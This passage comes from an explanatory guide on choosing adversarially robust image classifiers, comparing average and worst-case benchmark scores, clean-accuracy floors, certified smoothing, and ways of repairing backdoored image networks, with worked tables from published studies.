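| Average, 3rd | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with learned noise | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS with variation regularisation | 72.47 | 3.30 |
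| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | manifold regularisation | 72.14 | 2.47 |

Variation regularisation penalises a network for giving different outputs to two altered versions of the same picture. Manifold regularisation uses random changes instead of attacks, so its training covered only one of the 181 conditions. The three networks with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth on the average leaderboard and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 networks.

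The classifier with the best worst-case score has 16.4 points lower clean accuracy than the one with the best average score, and its average score is at least 4.2 points lower. Its worst-case score is at most 3.3 points higher. The average leader is the better choice unless the buyer expects an attacker who always finds the worst condition. Even against that attacker, the worst-case leader would fail on nearly every picture.

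The choice between the top two models on the average leaderboard is closer. The ℓ2-trained network's average score is 2.3 points lower than the leader's, but its clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher. Its training covered five conditions, compared with 16 for the leader. Someone who expects few attacks would do better with the ℓ2-trained network.

### Can scores near zero support a choice?

A worst-case score of 3.30 means the network kept 3.3% of the reference accuracy under some attack. If that reference was 50%, the three leaders classified about 165, 152 and 124 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Chance would typically move a count of 165 by about 13, as much as the gap between first and second place. The gap between first and third is harder to attribute to chance. But if the reference was 10%, the counts would be about 33, 30 and 25, and even the gap between first and third would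 be little evidence of a real difference.

The worst-case order also depends on the formula. Dai and colleagues tried dividing each network's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even if the two came from different attacks. Because the divisor is the same for every network, this ranks networks by their lowest raw accuracy. The same three networks lead, but in reverse order, with manifold regularisation first. Changing the average score in the same way, by dividing the mean accuracy by the mean reference accuracy, left the top three in the same order.

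A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture shows how low these scores are. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so this classifier is right 10% of the time under any attack. No reference accuracy can exceed 100%, so its worst-case score is at least 10, three times the leader's. The benchmark excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, so it would not accept this one, but a buyer who applied the worst-case rule alone would have to prefer it to the leader. The rule therefore needs a minimum clean accuracy to make sense here.

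The differences among these three scores are therefore too small and fragile to base a purchase on. The worst-case leaderboard does support Dai and colleagues' broader conclusion that all 16 networks do worse than random guessing against an attacker who can use the worst of these attacks.

A narrower set of attacks gives worst-case figures that a buyer can use. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks at one strength each. Training from scratch on whichever attack raised the loss most for each picture gave 37.4% union accuracy and 54.2% average accuracy. Introducing the attacks one after another gave 34.9% and 58.9%. The sequential method is therefore 4.7 points better against an attacker who picks an attack at random, but 2.5 points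 worse against one who finds the best attack for each picture. If those are the only two kinds of attacker, training from scratch is better only when the second kind carries out more than about 65% of attacks. The sequential network also had 3.3 points higher clean accuracy and took less than half as long to train, but training from scratch did better on the two other datasets.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports results for ten RobustBench networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. These figures need caution because the abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, while the paper's results put that gap at 11.2 points. *AUTO-ART* also redefines the competitiveness ratio and the stability constant, so its values for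 them cannot be compared with those in MultiRobustBench.

### The stability constant

The leaderboards also list a stability constant, meant to show whether accuracy drops sharply when an attack becomes slightly harder or changes type. Dai and colleagues measure an attack's difficulty, s, by the error of the reference network trained on it. They take each pair of an attack P₁ covered in training and any other attack P₂ whose difficulty is within 3 points, and find the largest value of

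|acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|.

Suppose the references have an error rate of 30% on one attack and 32% on another, and a network's accuracy is 70% on the first and 50% on the second. The network's accuracy differs by 20 points and the references' error rate by 2, so the value for this pair is 20/2, or 10, where lower is better.

The published constants are much larger, at 1,901 for the leader on the average board, 458 for the network in second place and 4,947 for the worst-case leader. Accuracy cannot change by more than 100 points, so a constant of 1,901 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by no more than about 0.05 points, or five pictures in 10,000. The constant therefore depends heavily on which two attacks happened to be almost equally difficult. This would also explain why changing the 3-point limit affected only the network with manifold regularisation.

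That network has a constant of only 1.75, which makes it look thousands of times more stable than the others on the worst-case leaderboard. The constant is this low because the network was trained only on unaltered pictures, so the comparison can start only from those, and few attacks are about as easy. With a limit of 1 point, its constant falls to zero. In December 2025 the MultiRobustBench website, which still described the same nine attacks and 20 strengths, advised using the constant mainly to compare defences trained against the same threat model. Among the four ℓ2-trained networks, the constant ranges from 458 to 1,110, the latter for ordinary adversarial training. Even that difference deserves little weight in a choice, given how the constant is calculated.

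### How long to train

The choice between average and worst case also affects which saved copy of a network a developer keeps. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against LPIPS changes for 200 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and tested a copy saved every five epochs. The average score generally rose during training while the worst-case score fell, so a developer who goes by the worst case would keep an earlier copy than one who goes by the average. Picking a copy by its test score also makes that score too high.

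Elastic attacks caused the fall. When the researchers computed the lowest ratio separately for each attack type, it rose during training for nearly every other type, although the ratio for LPIPS itself slipped after about 100 epochs. Without elastic attacks in the test, the worst-case rule would probably also choose a copy from late in training. Dai and colleagues say in their conference slides that attacks that move pixels generally dominate the worst-case scores.

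The researchers tried the obvious remedy of adding elastic attacks to the training and using whichever of the two attacks gave the higher loss, but the curves hardly changed. They don't explain why.

With ℓ∞ training, the worst-case score fell quickly during the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Dai and colleagues point out that an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it gets about 10% right even under the worst attack. Training makes the network useful on ordinary pictures but also gives an attacker something to exploit, so choosing by worst-case score alone would mean keeping the untrained network.

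Whether models are ranked by average or worst-case score also affects other design decisions. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score for every kind of training tested. The worst-case score fell with ℓ2 training, rose with training against all three norms, and barely changed with ℓ∞ or LPIPS training. Among networks trained against the three norms together, ResNet-34 had the best average score and the smaller ResNet-18 had the best worst-case score.

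### Adding or removing an attack

Removing one attack type from MultiRobustBench removes 20 of its 181 conditions, or about 11% of the weight in the average. The worst-case score may depend entirely on those 20. Adding or removing an attack can change this score much more for one network than for another, and can reverse their ranking.

The results of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues contain such reversals. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks, most with an added penalty, against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes and tested each on 12 attacks. The noise penalties discourage large changes in the network's output when random noise is added to the picture. The table gives the accuracies of four of these networks, with the lowest accuracy recalculated without StAdv or an attack called Pixel.

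| Training | Mean | Lowest | Lowest without StAdv | Lowest without Pixel | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, variation penalty | 48.9 | 13.4 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2, Gaussian noise penalty | 49.3 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| ℓ∞, uniform noise penalty | 51.6 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| ℓ∞, Gaussian noise penalty | 52.1 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 34.6 | 6.3 |

Across all ten networks, the worst-attack rule selects the ℓ∞ network with uniform noise. Leaving out any one of the 11 attacks other than Pixel doesn't change this choice. If we leave out Pixel, the ℓ∞ network with Gaussian noise wins by 1.2 points. Leaving out StAdv reverses the order of the two ℓ2 networks. A buyer can run this check on any table of results in a few minutes to see which attack the choice depends on. Here the buyer needs to decide whether Pixel is a realistic threat. If that is unclear, the Gaussian version's 2.6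 points of extra clean accuracy are a reasonable argument for choosing it.

In every row, union accuracy is far below the lowest accuracy on any single attack, because these attacks fool the networks on different pictures. Of the two ℓ2 networks, the one that is 3.1 points more accurate on the worst attack is 1.2 points less accurate on the union.

Larger attack sets are less likely to miss an important attack, but they take more computation. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that one benchmark proposed 18 attacks but used only eight, at three strengths, to limit the computation needed for ImageNet tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests many more networks on fewer attacks, with 1,440 training configurations and five types of change.

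### Choosing before the next attack appears

Networks that are equally robust to known attacks can differ in their robustness to unforeseen ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained one network against ℓ2 changes in the standard way and another with a penalty on the distance between its output scores for the original and altered pictures. Their accuracies are 69.7% and 69.8% under ℓ2 attacks, but 2.1% and 48.2% under StAdv, which neither had seen in training. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled the training time. The second network is the better choice for anyone concerned about new attacks, though StAdv has no equivalent of AutoAttack, and a stronger version might narrow the gap.

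Developers can also update a network when a new attack appears, but this may weaken it against old ones. Training the ordinary network further on StAdv alone reduced its ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both stages of training, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The researchers also updated the network with the penalty on a mixture of ℓ2 and StAdv attacks. If the buyer knows of only those two attacks, the mixed update is slightly better than the update on StAdv alone, with a union accuracy of 55.8% compared with 55.0%. When ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks are added to the test, the mixed update is clearly worse, with 15.3% compared with 21.1%. The ℓ∞ attack accounts for almost all of that difference.

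Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues use a standard with two error limits for this situation. One is strict and applies to attacks that have been known for some time. The other is looser and applies for a fixed period after a new attack appears, while the developer updates the network. A buyer might require 50% union accuracy on the known attacks and 20% when new ones appear. Both updated networks meet the first requirement, but only the one updated on StAdv alone meets the second.

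## A brain-inspired defence and the required level of clean accuracy

A buyer can set minimum requirements for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) uses both to choose the settings of a brain-inspired defence. In 2019, Li and colleagues trained image networks to treat two pictures as similar when a mouse's visual cortex responds to them in similar ways. Their networks resisted noise and some attacks better, but the method requires recordings from mouse brains. Attias and colleagues found that the cortical similarities, as predicted by a model fitted to the recordings, have a correlation of 0.83 with the similarity of the pictures' pixel values, so they replaced the recordings with a calculation on pixels.

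The method adds a second term, called a regulariser, to the training loss:

L = L_task + α · L_sim

L_sim = Σ (arctanh Sᵢⱼ − arctanh Tᵢⱼ)²

L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the strength of the added term. The sum runs over pairs of pictures i and j. Sᵢⱼ measures how similar the network's internal values are for the two pictures, and Tᵢⱼ is the target for that similarity. The target is 1 if the pixel similarity is above a threshold Th, −1 if it is below −Th, and 0 otherwise. (In practice the targets are set just short of 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite at those values.) With Th = 0.8, a pair with a pixel similarity of 0.9 has a target of 1, and a pair with 0.5 has a target of 0. The network thus learns to give near-duplicates almost the same internal values.

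This takes little computation compared with adversarial training, because it doesn't run attacks during training. Attias and colleagues added 16 pairs of pictures to each batch of 64 training pictures, and training a small network took about 34 minutes on one GPU.

### Better against some attacks but not all

Most of the experiments use α = 10 and Th = 0.8. Attias and colleagues trained seven networks for each version of the method, each with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The spread in results across the seven shows how much of a difference could be due to chance.

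The tests exposed greyscale CIFAR-10 networks to random noise and three attacks. The first attack transfers pictures that the fast gradient sign method made to fool an undefended network. The second, the Boundary Attack, starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and moves it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The third, SimBA, changes one pixel or frequency component at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. The defended networks did better than undefended ones against noise, transferred pictures and the Boundary Attack, but not against SimBA. Networks trained with the mouse data had the same weakness.

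These tests are fairly weak. None of the attacks uses the defended network's gradients, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that resists attackers without full access may still fail against those who have it. The Boundary Attack normally ran for only 50 steps, although it typically needs far more queries than gradient attacks do. Attias and colleagues aimed to reproduce the benefit of the mouse data without using mice, and the tests are adequate for that purpose. They do not claim to match the best adversarially trained networks.

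### A rule that accepts several settings

Attias and colleagues propose two conditions for choosing α and Th. Write R for the accuracy of the defended network and U for that of the undefended one, with a subscript 0 for unaltered pictures and D for strongly distorted ones. A setting is acceptable if

R₀/U₀ ≥ 0.9 and R_D/U_D > 1.

The first condition sets a minimum clean accuracy relative to the undefended network, and the user chooses the level. The second requires some improvement under distortion. The invented percentages below illustrate the rule.

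| Setting | Clean | Noise | Transferred attack | R₀/U₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90 | 20 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Weak | 88 | 35 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 85 | 45 | 38 | 0.94 |
| Strong | 82 | 50 | 36 | 0.91 |
| Very strong | 80 | 58 | 45 | 0.89 |

Weak, Medium and Strong all pass. Weak has the highest clean accuracy of the three, Medium is the most accurate under the transferred attack, and Strong is the most accurate under noise, so the buyer needs another rule to choose among them. Attias and colleagues don't offer one. They used the same pair of values for eight of their ten combinations of datasets, and they say that they did not search widely and that better settings probably exist.

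The second condition is easy to meet. The undefended network scores 20% under noise, so a network that scored 21% would pass. The condition is even easier to meet under the transferred attack, because its images were designed to fool an undefended network. If U_D comes from that same network, a second undefended network trained from another seed would probably pass. A buyer who wants real robustness should require a stated minimum accuracy under distortion, or at least a gain too large to be due to chance.

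### Can a noise test stand in for the attacks?

Attias and colleagues observed that trends "tend to align" across attacks, though they describe their experiments as limited. They conclude that a quick test with Gaussian noise is often enough to screen settings before running tests that need more computation.

Two of their other results are exceptions that give reason for caution. The defence helps against noise but not against SimBA. An earlier version of the method, which used the pixel similarities directly as targets without a threshold, improved robustness to Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack but not to the transferred attack. A buyer who tested that version only with noise would have approved it.

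Random noise is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. A noise test still seems reasonable for discarding settings, because a setting that doesn't help even against noise is unlikely to be worth testing further. It is less suitable for ranking the rest. In the invented table, Strong ranks above Medium under noise but below it under the transferred attack.

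### Moving the floor by one point

Suppose the buyer chooses the setting with the highest accuracy under noise among those that meet the floor. A ratio of 0.9 sets the floor at 81%, so the buyer chooses Strong. If the floor drops by one point to 80%, Very strong also qualifies, and the buyer chooses it instead. Very strong is 2 points less accurate than Strong on clean pictures but 8 points more accurate under noise. By the earlier break-even formula, it has the higher expected accuracy whenever noise affects more than 20% of inputs, but a floor of 81% excludes it however common noise is.

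This objection is serious if nobody can explain why the floor is 81% and not 80%. A ratio of 0.9 looks like a round number, and its effect depends on the task. If the undefended network is 90% accurate, a floor of 81% lets the error rate rise from 10% to 19%. If the network is 99% accurate, as on handwritten digits, the floor is 89.1% and the error rate can rise from 1% to 10.9%. The ratio can also be too lenient to help, as it would exclude none of the RobustBench entries discussed earlier.

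The objection is weaker when the required level comes from how the buyer will use the classifier. A company whose staff can correct 1,900 errors in every 10,000 pictures has a reason to require 81%. At 80%, the classifier makes 2,000 errors, and 100 of them go uncorrected. Even then, 8 more points of accuracy under noise may be worth 100 extra errors, so the company should check the classifiers just below 81% before it rejects any of them.

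A buyer with no such reason can work out the choice for every floor. Here it is Very strong for floors up to 80%, Strong above that up to 82%, Medium up to 85% and Weak up to 88%. Strong is the best choice over a range of only two points, so it is a fragile choice unless the buyer is sure of the requirement. The measurements are also hardly precise enough for such a narrow range, because with 10,000 test pictures, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way, before counting differences between seeds.

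Part of the problem comes from testing only a few settings. Because α can take any value, the developer could train a network between Strong and Very strong. If accuracy changes smoothly with α, a network with 81% clean accuracy would score about 54% under noise. Lowering the floor from 81% to 80% would then raise accuracy under noise by about 4 points instead of 8, and the chosen setting would shift slightly instead of jumping.

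### Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy

Adjustable settings also allow a fairer comparison between methods. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, propose tuning each method to the same clean accuracy before comparing robustness. They studied randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a proof gives a radius within which no alteration can change the answer, although sampling error leaves a small chance that this guarantee is wrong. The average certified radius is the mean of these radii, counting a wrongly labelled picture as zero.

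Researchers usually compared such methods at the same noise level, σ. Nandi and colleagues show how this can mislead, using ℓ1 radii on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4 | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4 | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2 | 0.967 |

Gaussian smoothing has the larger radius at equal noise, but uniform smoothing has more than twice the radius of Gaussian smoothing when their clean accuracies are roughly equal. The remaining 1.2-point difference in clean accuracy is far too small to explain the gap.

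The formula for uniform noise shows why the first comparison was unfair. If the noise runs from −λ to λ and the correct label wins a share ρ of the noisy copies, the certified ℓ1 radius is

2λ(ρ − 0.5), where λ = √3 · σ.

Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the certified radius cannot exceed λ, however good the network is. This limit is 0.43 at σ = 0.25 and 1.73 at σ = 1. The same value of σ therefore puts the two methods at quite different points on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

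The ranking of methods can still depend on which clean accuracy the researcher picks. Nandi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones at seven levels of clean accuracy from 45% to 75%. Their method has the highest average over the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii at every level. On ℓ2 alone, it leads at six levels but trails the better of the earlier methods at 70%, with 0.637 against 0.648. Someone who needs 70% clean accuracy and cares only about ℓ2 therefore has a slight reason to prefer that earlier method.

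Requiring equal clean accuracy is also different from setting a minimum, because a minimum allows a method to exceed it. Plain Gaussian smoothing has an average radius of 0.492 at 45.9% clean accuracy and 0.527 at 60.3%. A buyer who needs at least 45% would choose the second setting, which is better on both measures. The new method leads by 0.304 when the methods are compared at exactly 45%. The relevant comparison for a purchase lets each method use its best setting at or above 45%, and there the lead is 0.269.

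### Flat curves that start low

A method with low accuracy can appear robust because attacks have little accuracy to reduce. *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta, 2026) contains a clear example. In federated learning, many computers, called clients, train a shared network without pooling their data, and a server combines their updates. A malicious client can damage the network or plant a backdoor, a hidden fault introduced during training. Mathur and colleagues simulated 20 clients training partly quantum networks and measured accuracy as the share of malicious clients rose to 50%. Attack strength here means that share, not the size of a change to a picture.

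The table gives percentages for handwritten digits. Five rows are defences, which are rules for combining updates, meant to limit the influence of malicious clients. Plain averaging is the undefended case, and its figure under attack is the mean of the 24 results that Mathur and colleagues published for it.

| Rule for combining updates | No attackers | Mean with attackers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
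| Krum | 48.13 | 46.81 | 1.32 |
| Multi-Krum | 85.00 | 69.83 | 15.17 |
| FLGuardian | 76.53 | 55.22 | 21.31 |
| FoolsGold | 89.15 | 67.01 | 22.14 |
| Mud-HoG | 91.79 | 69.05 | 22.74 |
| Plain averaging | 92.65 | 67.84 | 24.81 |

Krum loses only 1.32 points and has by far the flattest curve, but it is also the least accurate rule in both columns. Mathur and colleagues attribute its apparent stability to poor performance before any attack. Comparing the share of accuracy each rule keeps is just as misleading, since Krum keeps 97% of its original accuracy and Mud-HoG only 75%. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture would get a perfect score on both measures because its answers never change.

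The two conditions that Attias and colleagues use prevent this mistake. One sets a minimum clean accuracy of 83.4% (nine tenths of 92.65%), which excludes Krum and FLGuardian. The other requires more accuracy under attack than plain averaging, which also excludes FoolsGold and leaves Multi-Krum and Mud-HoG.

On CIFAR-10, no defence meets the second condition. Mud-HoG has the highest mean accuracy under attack of the five defences, at 50.70%, but plain averaging has a published mean of 56.07%. This comparison assumes that Mathur and colleagues tested the defences with the same shares of malicious clients. The results are also erratic, with accuracy sometimes rising as malicious clients are added. Still, a buyer who compared only the five defences would miss that plain averaging with no defence may have been the better option.

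### When the buyer cannot observe the attack

Clean accuracy is sometimes the only thing a buyer can measure. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a small trigger pattern to some training pictures and changing their labels. The trained network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who downloads such a network doesn't know the trigger, so they can't test whether a repair has removed the backdoor.

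Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repair a pair of tampered networks with a small set of trusted pictures. If the two networks have weights w₁ and w₂, they train a curved path between them:

φ(t) = (1−t)² w₁ + 2t(1−t) θ + t² w₂

Each value of t from 0 to 1 gives a complete network. Training adjusts θ so that networks along the path classify the trusted pictures well. Most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the backdoor, and those near the ends of that range kept most of their clean accuracy. A user who can't see the trigger could therefore move away from one end of the path until clean accuracy has fallen as far as they will allow.

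That is a sensible way to choose a point on one path, but the same allowance can lead to a disastrous choice between repair methods. These results are from CIFAR-10 with 250 trusted images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Path connection (t = 0.1) | 77% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 74% | 1.9% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 82% | 79% |

One of the tampered networks started at 85% clean accuracy, so if the buyer allows a loss of 5 points, the defended network must keep at least 80%. Only the pruned network does, and its backdoor still works on 79% of pictures with the trigger. Pruning changed the network's behaviour least, and it preserved the backdoor along with the accuracy. A buyer therefore needs separate evidence that a method removes backdoors, for instance from testing it on networks in which the buyer has planted one.

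The opposite mistake is to check only whether the backdoor is gone. A network reduced to guessing passes that check because it no longer responds to its input, including the trigger. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report in *TARE* that an early version of one defence left networks with 10% clean accuracy, and that their test had counted these as successful repairs. They now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its level before the repair. The exact threshold probably matters little, because it is meant to catch ruined networks and most of those fall far below it.

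### The reference for clean-accuracy loss

An allowed loss of clean accuracy has to be measured from a baseline. Benchmarks of backdoor defences usually measure the drop from the poisoned network's clean accuracy before the repair to its clean accuracy afterwards. Xu and colleagues also ran each defence on a twin, a network with the same training recipe and seed but at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant a working backdoor. The twin's loss shows how much accuracy the defence takes away when there is no backdoor to remove. These are mean losses in percentage points over 11 seeds, for a standard attack called BadNets.

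| Defence | Loss on poisoned network | Loss on twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-tuning retrains the network on clean pictures, NAD retrains it with a second network as a guide, and SAU and I-BAU train it to unlearn the backdoor. SAU lowers clean accuracy less than NAD does on the poisoned network, but far more on the twin. A buyer who allows a loss of 2 points would therefore accept SAU and reject NAD based on the poisoned network's results, but do the reverse based on the twin's.

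The appropriate column depends on how likely the network is to contain a backdoor. If that probability is p, the expected loss is

(1−p) · loss on twin + p · loss on poisoned network.

NAD and SAU have equal expected losses at p = 0.77. A buyer who scans every downloaded network as a precaution, expecting most to be clean, should therefore expect a smaller loss from NAD. The reversal doesn't affect the best choice in this table, because fine-tuning has a smaller loss than either on both networks and removed the BadNets backdoor every time. Fine-tuning is much less reliable elsewhere. On four other attacks, fine-tuning, NAD and a pruning method together removed the backdoor in one of 69 runs.

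Xu and colleagues are cautious about such reversals. They count four pairs of defences that change order when p is below 0.24, but they identified these pairs after seeing the data, and their planned test had failed. None of the reversals held on the two other attacks they checked.

Changing only the starting accuracy cannot change how defences rank against a single attack. They all begin with the same poisoned network, so a different starting accuracy raises or lowers every accuracy loss equally. NAD and SAU swap ranks because the defences ran on a different network, and SAU does more harm to an unpoisoned one. The starting accuracy does matter when someone averages losses over several attacks or looks at one loss on its own.

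In BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, three of the sixteen attacks come with a training schedule that never lowers the learning rate. The networks they produce have unusually low clean accuracy before any defence is applied, and a defence that retrains them can appear to improve it. Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule for one of these attacks, WaNet, and measured the average loss of clean accuracy that three defences caused. The loss was −1.84 points, an apparent gain, with the faulty schedule and +0.78 with the corrected one. Giving BadNets the faulty schedule had the opposite effect, changing its loss from +0.50 to −2.08. The paper introducing one defence, TSBD, reported a higher average clean accuracy with the defence (91.70%) than without it (91.34%). If the two results from undertrained networks are left out, the average is lower with TSBD than without it.

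The relative floor that Attias and colleagues use has the same weakness. Suppose better training raised the undefended network's accuracy in the invented table from 90% to 93%. The floor would rise from 81% to 83.7%, and Strong would fail even though it hadn't changed. A developer could also get more settings accepted by training the undefended network badly. A buyer can avoid this by setting the floor at a fixed accuracy, or by comparing with the best undefended network available.

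## Choosing by expected damage or by a composite score

A buyer can choose among the classifiers that meet a minimum clean accuracy by reducing each one's results to a single number. The number can estimate something the buyer cares about, such as the damage attacks would do, or it can be a weighted sum of measures that have no common unit.

### Attacks that succeed and go unnoticed

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, estimate how likely an attack is to do damage. An alteration does damage if it changes the classifier's answer and nobody notices it. Someone who wants to get a copyrighted photograph past an upload filter, for instance, needs the filter to misjudge it and the moderators to see nothing odd. So

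P(damage) = P(success) × P(undetected | success).

Multiplying this by the cost of a successful attack gives the expected loss. Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that the cost is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect the choice.

To estimate the probability, they simulate the attacker. For each picture, they run every attack the attacker might have and keep the smallest alteration that works. The attacker cannot test the detector, and assumes that smaller changes are harder to notice. The size of that alteration is d(x), the same quantity that gives the robustness curve. If u(t) is the chance that a change of size t goes undetected, the estimate over N pictures is

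damage = (1/N) Σ u(d(x)).

Pictures on which every attack fails add nothing to the damage. Suppose the smallest successful changes to three pictures have sizes 2, 4 and 8, and every attack fails on a fourth. If people miss changes of those sizes 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, the damage is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/4, or 0.4.

Having people inspect altered pictures is slow, and each new classifier means new alterations to inspect. Klemenc and Trittenbach avoid repeating the inspection by assuming that detection depends on the size of a change and not on which classifier it fools. An operator can then measure u once for each application, though portraits and violent scenes would need separate measurements. The assumption only has to hold on average, but it could fail if attacks on one classifier produce visible shapes while attacks on another produce faint noise of the same maximum size.

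Two familiar measures are special cases of this estimate. If u is 1 up to some budget and 0 beyond it, the damage is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong at that budget. If u falls in a straight line from 1 at size zero to 0 at size E, then

damage = 1 − (area under the robustness curve up to E)/E.

A buyer who ranks classifiers by either measure is in effect assuming a detector of that kind.

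### Three defended networks and an undefended one

Klemenc and Trittenbach tried the estimate on four public CIFAR-10 networks, using 200 pictures and three gradient-based attacks at eight budgets each. They had no measurements of detection, so they assumed a detector about as sensitive to changes as the average network in the comparison:

u(t) = 1 − average attack success rate at size t.

| Network | Estimated damage | Success at 2/255 | Success at 8/255 | Smallest change found |
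|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.76 | 70% | 100% | 0.00018 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% | 0.00020 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% | 0.00119 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% | 0.00095 |

Engstrom-Robust does better than Rice-Overfit at 2/255 and worse at 8/255. Rice-Overfit ranks second on estimated damage, but only by 0.01, which is too small a margin to justify preferring it. The differences in success rates are also small, at 8 and 12 pictures.

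Carmon-Semi has the lowest estimated damage. It would also rank first with any other detector that notices larger changes more often, because attacks succeed less often on it than on the other classifiers at every plotted size.

Second place does depend on the detector. Suppose people never notice changes up to 2/255, always notice changes above 8/255, and miss a share q of those in between. The damage is then 0.16 + 0.32q for Engstrom-Robust and 0.20 + 0.22q for Rice-Overfit. Engstrom-Robust is the safer of the two if people miss fewer than 40% of the medium-sized changes, and Rice-Overfit is safer if they miss more. Carmon-Semi's damage is 0.13 + 0.20q, which is lower than both at every q. A buyer who couldn't use Carmon-Semi could choose between the other two by showing people a few hundred altered pictures to estimate q.

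The estimate also depends on how strong the attacks are. Carmon-Semi is the extra-data network from Croce and Hein's tests, in which AutoAttack made it misclassify about 40% of pictures at 8/255, compared with 33% here. Some of the difference may come from the small sample, but the attacks here were probably weaker too. If they underestimated the error rates of Engstrom-Robust and Rice-Overfit by different amounts, that alone could reverse a difference of 0.01.

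The last column of the table ranks a different network first, Rice-Overfit, and puts Engstrom-Robust almost level with the undefended network. Klemenc and Trittenbach object to ranking by the smallest change found because a single picture determines each value. Testing more pictures can only lower it, and with enough of them it approaches zero for every network. All four values are already less than a third of one colour level, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Klemenc and Trittenbach also reject the mean change, because a few very robust pictures can raise it. In the damage estimate, no picture can count for more than 1/N.

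### A detector inferred from the competitors

The assumed detector is not based on human eyesight. The average success rate across the four networks at 8/255 is 56%, so the formula assumes that people miss 44% of changes of that size. Leaving the undefended network out of the average would raise this assumed miss rate to 59%.

The scores are also meaningful only relative to the pool of networks being compared. A network's score is the chance that a random picture tested on a random network from the pool needs a larger change than a random picture tested on the network being scored. Averaging over all the networks compares two random draws from the same pool, so the average must be about one half, or slightly less if there are ties. The four published scores average 0.49, and four much better networks would have the same average. A score of 0.33 therefore does not mean that a third of attacks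 would do damage. When there is no detector, Klemenc and Trittenbach claim only that the scores compare networks with one another.

Even the comparison between two classifiers can depend on which others are in the pool. For example, we can add a third classifier, R, to P and Q, the two invented classifiers from the discussion of robustness curves.

| Classifier | Smallest fooling changes | Damage without R | Damage with R |
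|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 1.5 | | 0.58 |

R is no more robust than P at any budget, so nobody would choose it, but including it in the comparison moves P ahead of Q. This happens because adding R makes the assumed detector more sensitive to changes of almost every size, and the increase is larger on average at the sizes that fool P than at size 1, where Q fails. The largest increase is at size zero, where there is no change to detect. An operator who measures detection directly avoids these problems, because u then does not depend on which networks are compared.

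### Nine measures on one scale

A buyer may also care about properties that have nothing to do with attacks. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures:

- accuracy on ordinary pictures
- robustness to attacks
- robustness to corruptions such as blur or JPEG compression
- robustness to unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches
- calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right
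- class balance, or how evenly it performs across classes
- object focus, or how little it relies on the background
- shape bias, or how far it relies on shape rather than texture
- number of parameters, as a proxy for running cost

Robustness to attacks was measured as accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, each divided by clean accuracy.

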